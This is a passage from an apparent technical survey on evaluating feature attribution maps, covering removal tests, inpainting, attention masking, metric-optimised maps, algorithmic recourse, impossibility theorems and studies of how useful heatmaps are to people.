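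Generative models can fill a removed region with more detail than a smooth patch. Agarwal and Nguyen used one inside three attribution methods, including occlusion and LIME. Covering only background with a grey square still changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for generated content. All three methods did better on an ordinary deletion test when they used generated content, with LIME's area under the curve falling from 0.136 to 0.117 on one dataset. That test set pixels to zero, so the improvement did not come from using the same replacement in the maps and the test. The experiment shows that generated content can help make attribution maps, but it is only indirect evidence about using generated content to test them.

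A generator that fills in a removed region can paint the removed object back in. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) describes a newer model that did this with three rose hips, using a few pixels at the edge of the fruit that the mask had missed. Widening the mask by eight pixels made the rose hips disappear, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. In a house photo, sun loungers around a removed pool might likewise lead the generator to paint a new pool. The predicted price would then hardly change, and a map that correctly highlighted the pool would look wrong.

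The opposite task, rebuilding a background from the bird alone, is even harder. When Agarwal and Nguyen used their generator for this, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. An insertion test needs this kind of reconstruction in its early steps, and a deletion test needs it near the end.

A painted-in patch is not always more natural than a flat one, because the result depends on the quality of the generator. Lindl and colleagues compared altered photos with real ones using a standard distance between their high-level features, where lower is more realistic. Their own method scored 6.7 and plain average colours scored 30.5, but the generator from Agarwal and Nguyen's study scored 56.5. Lindl and colleagues' method took 12 seconds per explanation instead of 4, and its maps varied slightly more between runs than ordinary LIME's, possibly because the content painted into one hole depends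 on which other parts are missing.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* also objects that an evaluator who uses a generator loses precise control over the edit. If the generator paints a road where the pool was, the price falls both because the pool is gone and because a road has appeared. A control edit helps to detect such side effects. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates its input without the content in question and compares the result with the same number of random deletions.

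### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly updates its representation of each patch by mixing in information from the others, using weights called attention. An evaluator can remove a patch by setting the attention it receives to zero. This leaves the patch out of the calculation, so nothing has to replace it.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares this approach with three fixed replacements on breast MRI scans. Its model classifies a scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and seven attribution methods produce maps to explain its predictions for 116 test scans. Two of the methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only the attention weights, so they produce the same map for every class. The other five, shown in the table, use gradients for a particular class. Each test removes patches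 in order of attribution, 5% at a time. The score is the area under the confidence curve, averaged over the three classes, and a lower score is better.

| Map | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
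| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 against 0.355 for random removal, and their 95% intervals overlap. With attention masking, it scored 0.336 against 0.512, and the intervals are far apart. The maps were the same in both tests. The score for random removal changed most, because black patches lowered the model's confidence quickly wherever they fell. The study's "black" and "white" values were outside the range found in the test scans, so the inputs were unusually strange.

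The leading method also changed. Gradient attention rollout came first with black patches, Grad-CAM came first with white patches and with patches set to the scan's darkest value, and the two tied with attention masking. These differences are too small to mean much, since the intervals for the two methods overlap in every column. The more reliable result is that black patches hid a clear difference between good maps and random ones, so an evaluator who used only black might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

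Other choices also affected the order. With attention masking, Grad-CAM led on insertion, at 0.637 against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout and 0.505 for random. Gradient attention rollout led when the deletion test stopped after the first 30% of patches, at 0.110 against 0.117. (GMAR's place is uncertain because the paper gives it deletion scores of both 0.412 and about 0.445 with attention masking.)

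The two methods that use only attention scored 0.407 and 0.413 on deletion. For a fair comparison, the researchers averaged each gradient-based map over all three classes, which worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from computing its map for the class being explained.

The model was right on only 57% of the test scans. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one, but the ranking may not carry over to other models. Attention masking works only on transformers, and a scan with most of its patches missing is still unlike a complete one. In regression, the model still predicts some price for a fully masked photo, and that price becomes the reference value whether or not it means anything to the user.

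### Maps made to score well on the test

Some new methods search for the order of removal that gives the best deletion or insertion score. The simplest is a greedy search, which divides the image into regions, tries each one, keeps the one that improves the score most, and repeats with the rest. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves time by discarding unpromising regions early.

On 5,000 photos that a large vision transformer classified correctly, these were the results:

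| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 |
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 |

The searches won easily on insertion and deletion, the two tests they were designed to optimise. On μFidelity, which they did not optimise, the plain gradient did slightly better than either search. The large gap on insertion and deletion was therefore specific to those tests. This doesn't show that the gradient is the better method, because all the μFidelity scores are low and greedy search was just ahead of the gradient on a second network.

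A method can gain an advantage on a test by making the same edit that the test makes. RISE may have benefited in this way on the deletion test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method which scores words by zeroing them out should in theory get the best possible score on a deletion test that measures the resulting change in probability.

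A separate network can also be trained to produce maps that score well. Scoring a map involves sorting its pixels, which provides no useful gradient for training because a tiny change in a pixel's value either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sort with a smooth approximation, then trains the network to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area. The trained network produces a map in 0.016 seconds. A few more training steps on the image being explained improved its insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649.

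Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could teach the network to exploit weaknesses of the classifier instead of finding important content. They therefore rank larger squares during training, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. They also average their results over black, grey and blurred replacements. Even with these changes, the network scored worse than a slower method on one classifier on two further measures it wasn't trained on. On a second classifier, it scored better than that method on one of the two measures. They acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality.

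*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) also trains a network on the insertion score, and reports that the network's maps do well on other metrics too. The paper points out that one ranking can be best at every step only if the best set of three parts contains the best set of two, and so on. This condition fails if, for example, a dog's face is the best single part to restore but the two halves of a second dog are the best pair. A ranking that starts with the face then can't have the best pair as its first two parts. In such cases a search can only find a compromise, and its order shouldn't be read as a list of which parts matter most.

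An attribution method may be trained on, or copy, the same edits used to test it. This is fair if its map is meant only to show an order of removing parts that changes the output quickly, because the score measures that directly. The score is misleading as evidence that the map is more faithful in general than one made for another purpose. A comparison is fairer with edits that no competing method has trained on or copied, such as a different replacement value or regions of another shape.

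### Borrowing values from a real neighbour

For tables of numbers, an evaluator can often take replacement values from a real example instead of inventing them, as Hama and colleagues did with similar houses and collisions. The test then starts and ends at real inputs, and only the steps between them mix values from the two, whereas a deletion test that ends with a black image ends at an artificial input.

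Mixing features from two examples works best when the examples are similar and their features can vary separately. For example, if one house has 120 square metres, four bedrooms and two bathrooms, and its neighbour has 110 square metres, three bedrooms and one bathroom, someone could build a house with any mixture of those values.

Mixing features from two distant examples produces inputs that don't make sense. Swapping the floor area of a 35-square-metre studio into the record of a large family home gives a 35-square-metre house with five bedrooms. Choosing a close example doesn't always prevent this, because some features are tied together by definition. A forecast of electricity demand might use each day's lowest and highest temperatures. If one day ranges from 12 to 20 degrees and another from 2 to 9, replacing only the first day's high produces a day with a low of 12 and a high of 9.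 The same problem arises with totals and their parts, and with measurements linked by a physical law.

The remedy is to swap tied features together and compare the sum of their scores with the resulting change. This cannot test how the map divides credit within the group, which is a loss if the user cares about that division. But no possible day would let us measure how much the low mattered with the high held at 9.

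Evaluators can check for bad mixtures before running the test. A curve for a record with 16 features passes through only 15 mixtures, so checking each one against known rules takes little effort. If the rules aren't written down, the distance to the nearest training example gives a rough warning, as it did for the images in Picard and colleagues' study. If most of a map's score comes from the few mixtures far from any real example, the score is weak evidence of how the model behaves on ordinary inputs.

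Swapping in values from a neighbour also leaves some features untested. If both houses have a pool, the swap doesn't change that feature, so a wrong score for it goes unnoticed. Using several neighbours that differ in different ways leaves fewer features untested. In sparse data there may be no close neighbour, and an average or another plausible fixed value may then produce a more realistic input than values from a distant record.

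Altering photos and recordings takes more care than altering tables. Pasting a patch from one house photo into another leaves a visible seam, and the patch may show a garden where the other photo has a garage. Swaps are more reasonable where the inputs line up, as with faces photographed from the same angle. In a rainfall record, an evaluator could replace a whole storm with the same dates from a drier year. Replacing single hours could create bursts of rain that no storm produces, and a discharge model's response to them would be little evidence of how it forecasts real storms.

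## Whether a well-scored map can be acted on

Map B of the house photo passes every removal test, since the predicted price falls by $40,000 when someone edits out the pool. A neighbour without a pool might read the map as advice to build one. Building it may raise the model's prediction, may raise it by the $40,000 that the map suggests, and may raise the sale price. Painting a pool into the photo would raise the prediction by the full $40,000 but would not change the sale price.

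Removal tests and tests of a map's signs, sizes and predictions for particular edits check only the model's output. The PilotNet experiment also had this limit, since it changed the steering command without turning a car.

### Predicted gains that were not real

In *Drag-guided diffusion models for vehicle image generation*, Aréchiga, Permenter and colleagues (2023) used a regression model to steer an image generator towards cars with low aerodynamic drag. They trained the regression model on side views of cars, labelled with drag coefficients from fluid simulations. On test images, it explained 51% to 55% of the variation in drag, depending on the image features it used.

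The generator starts from a noisy picture and removes the noise in steps. At each step, Aréchiga and colleagues computed the gradient of the predicted drag with respect to the image, then adjusted the image slightly in the direction that lowered the predicted drag. The gradient is a signed attribution map, and the software acted on it immediately.

Predicted drag fell, and some redesigns looked sensible, such as a convertible that gained a roof. But in one example the car's outline hardly changed while the predicted drag fell sharply to below zero, which is physically impossible. A map of that prediction could still be faithful, because the altered pixels lowered the model's output.

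Aréchiga and colleagues could not measure the size of the error, because a side view doesn't determine a car's full shape and so has no single true drag. They could tell the prediction was wrong because it was negative. If it had been equally wrong but positive, the design might have passed for a good one.

Accuracy on ordinary test images did not predict this risk well. On those images, a version of the model built on random image features explained 55% of the variation, slightly more than the versions built on pretrained networks. But it made far larger errors than they did on the imperfect intermediate images that a generator produces.

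A forecast can also be right about one quantity but omit another that matters. In *MCD*, Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and Ahmed (2023) searched for small changes that would make a steel bicycle frame lighter. They used a regression model trained on simulations of 4,500 frames, each described by 37 variables. The table gives the model's predictions, averaged over three suggested designs for each request. A safety factor below 1 means the frame is expected to fail under the simulated load.

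| Request | Predicted mass | Predicted safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| None (original frame) | 4.26 kg | 1.24 |
| Mass under 3 kg | 2.0 kg | 0.52 |
| Mass under 3 kg, safety factor at least 1.5 | 2.3 kg | 1.8 |
| The same, keeping the frame steel | 2.7 kg | 1.9 |

The original frame's main weakness was a down tube with walls only 0.52 mm thick. When the only goal was to reduce mass, the search left that tube unchanged and removed material elsewhere. Even a perfect attribution map of the predicted mass would not reveal this weakness, because it contains no information about strength. Regenwetter and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a strength requirement. They also weighted the search toward designs close to known ones, since the model's predictions become unreliable far from its training data.

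### Raising a score without improving what it measures

The gap between a model's prediction and the real outcome matters most when the advice goes to people. Recourse is a change a person can make to obtain a wanted output, such as a better credit score. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts, which may raise the score without making the person more likely to repay a loan.

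Their model of the problem is a regression in which higher scores are better. The lender recommends the action a that maximises

w · (x + Δx(a)) − c(a)/κ,

where w holds the weights of a linear scoring model, x is the person's features, Δx(a) is how the action changes them, c(a) is its cost to the person, and a larger κ makes every action cheaper. The person's true creditworthiness appears nowhere in this formula.

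Suppose the score gives a weight of 1 to savings and 1 to the number of cards, and neither affects the other. With a cost of 4a² for savings and a² for cards, and κ = 2, the best action raises savings by 0.25 and the number of cards by 1, which raises the score by 1.25. If only savings affect repayment, also with a weight of 1, true creditworthiness rises by 0.25. An attribution map that highlights the cards describes the model correctly, but four-fifths of the score gain from acting on it brings no improvement in creditworthiness.

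Such advice can also make the model less accurate. Once many people have opened extra cards, the number of cards no longer predicts repayment as it did, and the lender has to retrain the model. Avasarala and colleagues look for a model that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have followed its advice. They tested this on partly simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. An ordinary model did worse by comparison the more people could change in response to advice. However, they calculated the "true" outcomes from an assumed causal model, so the experiment doesn't show how real borrowers would behave.

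Two proposals address this by recommending only changes that improve the real target. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) lets the model keep using features that people can game. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) also design the decision system to predict accurately both before and after people act, so someone who improves can expect the system to accept them. Both proposals require causal knowledge that an attribution map doesn't provide.

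### Which way to move a feature

Some users care only about the model's output. An engineer using a fast approximation of a simulator, for example, may only want to know whether increasing a setting raises the prediction. A map that passes a removal test may not show even that.

We can use Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 to explain two invented one-feature models, f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², at x = 1.

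| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| g(x) = 4x − 3x² | 0 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |

Resetting the feature to 0 lowers both outputs by exactly 1, as the attributions predict, so both maps pass that test perfectly. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. Someone who sees only the score of 1 can't tell which model they have.

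Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. (Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.) Suppose a user has to decide from the map alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

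specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and a coin flip already achieves ½ + ½.

The theorem applies when the reference lies outside the range of changes the user has in mind and the class of models is flexible enough for a model's behavior to change between the two, as neural networks are. It is also a worst-case result, and real training might rarely produce the worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks too. For each of eight datasets, they trained 10 networks and explained 20 examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the attribution had predicted which direction gave the higher output.

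SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The test may have been a little harsh on SHAP, because it took a larger positive score as evidence for increasing the feature. For example, if f(x) = 2x, x is 3 and its average is 5, the SHAP score is −4 because x is below average, yet increasing x still raises the output. Dividing the score by x's distance from the average, −2, would recover the correct slope of 2. The theorem rules out any such repair for flexible models in general, but a better rule might have helped on these networks.

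Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Testing one intended change to one feature takes a single extra run. The number of runs grows quickly when the user wants to search over combinations of features, and a map could still save work there by helping the user choose what to try first.

### Why recourse and robustness conflict

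People also expect advice to be stable, so that two nearly identical applicants hear nearly the same thing. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can in general combine this with always being useful. They define the two properties as follows:

- An attribution method is robust if its map is a continuous function of the input, so that a small enough change in the input never makes the map jump.
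- It is recourse sensitive if the map points towards a change that works whenever one exists. Formally, φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0, where y is an input that the person can reach and that improves the output enough. If the person can't reach any such input, the map may be anything.

The second definition is generous. It ignores the length of the attribution vector and accepts any direction that works.

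The conflict already appears with one feature and the function f(x) = x². Suppose a person can change x by at most 1 and wants the output to rise by at least 1. A full step to the right changes the output by

(x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1,

which is at least 1 only if x ≥ 0. A full step to the left changes it by

(x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x,

which is at least 1 only if x ≤ 0. Shorter steps don't succeed where a full step in the same direction fails.

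When x is above 0, only a step right works, so the attribution must be positive. When x is below 0, only a step left works, so it must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore equal zero at x = 0. An attribution of zero does not indicate a direction, even though a step either way from x = 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

A map could avoid this by jumping from −1 to +1 at x = 0, but then two people at −0.001 and 0.001 would get opposite answers even though their situations are almost the same.

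The conflict depends on how large a rise the person wants. If a rise of 0.5 is enough, a step in either direction works for anyone with x between −0.25 and 0.25, and a continuous attribution must cross zero somewhere in that range. If the person wants a rise of 2, a step works only from x ≥ 0.5 or x ≤ −0.5. The attribution can then cross zero between those two regions, where nobody can reach the target.

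By the theorem, under mild conditions, for any step limit and target there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The problem doesn't arise for linear models, for example, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models that people use in practice, since adding one squared term to a linear model can be enough to cause it.

Existing methods fail in different ways on f(x) = x². SmoothGrad gives 2x, whose sign shows which way to move x to raise the output, except at x = 0. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives x², which is exactly the drop in output when x is set to 0, so it passes a removal test at every point. But its value is positive at x = −1, where increasing x slightly would lower the output.

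Fokkema and colleagues also give a less abstract example. A website accepts a profile photo only if the person stands out from the background, and the model's output is the squared difference between the person's average brightness and the background's. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero, and the maps from LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were all flat. Either darkening or lightening the background would have got the photo accepted.

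They discuss several ways round the result:

- Accept that the map jumps at a few points. The points may be rare, but many people can still be close enough to one to have near neighbours with very different advice.
- Use only simple models. If the goal is to reach an acceptable output, both properties are possible when the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. Few useful models satisfy this.
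- Explain in terms of more abstract features. "Increase the contrast with the background" is good advice for the profile photo and leaves the choice of direction to the user.
- Return a set of directions instead of one. For f(x) = x², the set would contain only "left" below 0, only "right" above 0, and both at 0.

If none of these is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse. The set of directions seems the most practical option when it is short, because the person usually has information the model lacks about which change is easier to make. However, it doesn't provide a single score per feature, which makes attribution maps harder to draw.

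### Recommendations carried out on regression models

A few studies have acted on explanations of regression models, and they differ in how far they traced the effects of doing so. In *Actionable Attribution Maps for Scientific Machine Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) worked with a network that predicts a material's peak stress from a microscope image. They argued that a heatmap over the image is little use to a materials scientist, who can't change a pixel but may be able to make smaller crystals.

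The data came from images of 30 batches of material, cut into more than 60,000 tiles. Experts estimated four properties for each batch: crystal size, porosity, how varied the sizes were, and how flat-faced the crystals looked. Liu and colleagues trained an image generator to edit these properties, then searched for the edits that raised or lowered the predicted stress while changing the image as little as possible. The resulting "map" has four signed entries, one per property.

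They show results for one image from each of three batches (low, medium and high stress). Smaller, more varied and more flat-faced crystals raised the prediction in all three images. More porosity raised it in two and had little effect in the third. The advice is less specific than it looks, because making crystals more flat-faced in the generator also made them smaller and more varied.

The study includes no comparison with random edits or another method. Reconstructing an image without any intended edit could also shift the prediction slightly. Most importantly, nobody made or crushed a new batch, so the experiment shows that the model's output changed but not whether the material would be any stronger.

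Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, went further by checking the edited images with a second model. They edited face photos until a network's predicted age was close to a target, 80 for young faces and 10 for old ones. One method changes pixels and uses a diffusion model to filter out unnatural noise. The other changes a compressed description of the face and generates a new photo from it.

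Both methods stopped when the prediction was within 0.05 of the target, with ages rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ha and Bender then ran the edited photos through a second age model of the same design. On average, its predictions differed from the first model's by 0.260 for the pixel method and 0.184 for the other, so much of the change worked only on the model it was made for. The pixel method did keep the person more recognisable. Face-recognition software matched 93% of its edited photos to the originals, compared with 80% for the other method.

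A second model is a weak substitute for reality if both models learned the same mistake. The edits often added glasses to make a young face look older, so Ha and Bender used a separate image editor to put glasses on several people. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. The edits explain the model very well, because this new intervention confirmed the effect they predicted, but wearing glasses doesn't change a person's actual age.

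They could check the real quantity on artificial images, where the task was to predict how red a small square was, because the software could read the square's colour after the edit. The pixel method did better here, with an average colour error of 0.130 against 0.167, and it changed the background less. The ranking was reversed on faces, but there the comparison was with a second model rather than the truth.

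### Changing programs and measuring what they do

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2026), in *LLaMEA-SAGE*, report a case in which following an attribution led to a real measurement. LLaMEA, the system they built on, asks a language model to write optimisation algorithms, which are programs that search for the lowest value of a function. It runs each program, keeps the best ones and asks for variations. LLaMEA-SAGE adds advice to that request:

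1. Measure structural features of every program written so far, such as its length, number of parameters and number of branches.
2. Train a regression model to predict a program's performance from these features.
3. Use SHAP to find the feature with the largest absolute attribution, and use the sign to decide whether to increase or decrease it.
4. Tell the language model to try that change, then run the new program and record how well it performs.

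The score rewards programs that find good solutions early. Both versions used the same language model and had five runs, each testing up to 200 programs. On a set of five simple functions, LLaMEA-SAGE, the guided version, improved faster at first, but both versions ended at about the same level. The effect size over whole runs was 0.60, equivalent to the guided version winning 20 of the 25 possible pairings of runs. On a harder and more varied benchmark, the effect size was 0.36, or 17 of 25. There, the guided version's average after 50 programs was better than the unguided version's after 200.

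Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.44 for both). With only five paired runs, this test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, because even five wins out of five would give p = 0.06. The result is therefore encouraging but uncertain. Van Stein and colleagues say that cost limited the number of runs.

It is also unclear how much of any gain came from SHAP. In the first experiment the advice was almost always to increase something, usually the number of branches or parameters. The experiments did not test a version that always asked for more complex code or one that picked a feature at random, and either might have done as well. The language model largely ignored the advice when asked for a completely new algorithm, and mostly followed it when asked to refine an existing one.

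The sign rule has the weakness that appeared in the SHAP example with f(x) = 2x. If short programs do well, a short program's length can get a positive score, but that doesn't mean making the program longer would help. Van Stein and colleagues argue that even rough correlations can improve a search, without claiming that the features cause good performance. That is reasonable here because a bad suggestion wastes only one program, while a borrower or a patient who follows a bad suggestion loses more.

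### Whether the scores track usefulness to people

Most people who look at a heatmap use it to decide whether to trust the model rather than to change the input. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heatmaps help with this decision and whether localisation metrics can predict how much they help.

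They showed 320 members of the public a photo, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's confidence. Others saw a map from separate software that highlights the most prominent object, which served as a trivial control. A final group saw the three most similar training photos with the same label. The table gives average accuracy on a mix of ordinary photos and photos altered to fool the classifier.

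| Extra help | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object (control) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, the differences between the three kinds of map were not significant, so using the classifier to make a map did not clearly affect how useful it was. Heatmaps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photos and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. People with a map then beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 percentage points, but the control map helped as well. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone.

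Nguyen and colleagues compared each map's localisation scores with how often people judged the photo correctly. The correlation was highest for Grad-CAM on everyday objects, at 0.22 with intersection over union and 0.21 with the pointing game. In every other case it was between −0.12 and 0.07. People often answered correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object for themselves.

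This comparison covered only photos that the classifier had labelled correctly and did not include deletion or insertion scores. A later study included deletion, and *Sparks of Explainability* reports that across three datasets, faithfulness scores were poor predictors of how useful a method's maps were to people, and that the relation may even have been slightly negative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that discusses the same results, says the negative correlations appeared in two of the tasks, telling huskies from wolves and classifying leaves. In the third, on everyday photos, no attribution method beat the baseline.

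The negative correlations are weak evidence that faithfulness does harm, since each attribution method contributes only one point per dataset. The failure on everyday photos is more informative. *Sparks of Explainability* considers unfaithful maps as a possible cause, but finds that usefulness was more closely related to how similar the highlighted features of two classes looked. If maps correctly highlight the head of both a husky and a wolf, people still don't know what about the head led the model to choose one class over the other.

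Ratings by people don't show whether a map can be acted on either. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) compared such ratings with ROAD, the removal test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, and concluded that the two capture different aspects of an explanation. A highly rated map also may not help anyone make a better decision.

There is less evidence on regression tasks. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which Integrated Gradients maps did not significantly improve people's guesses of age from photos of faces, and another in which attributions helped people little in predicting house prices and sometimes made their predictions worse. Someone who guesses 40 when the model predicts 50 has to decide how far to move towards the model's answer, and they can't tell from a highlighted patch of skin how many years it accounts for.
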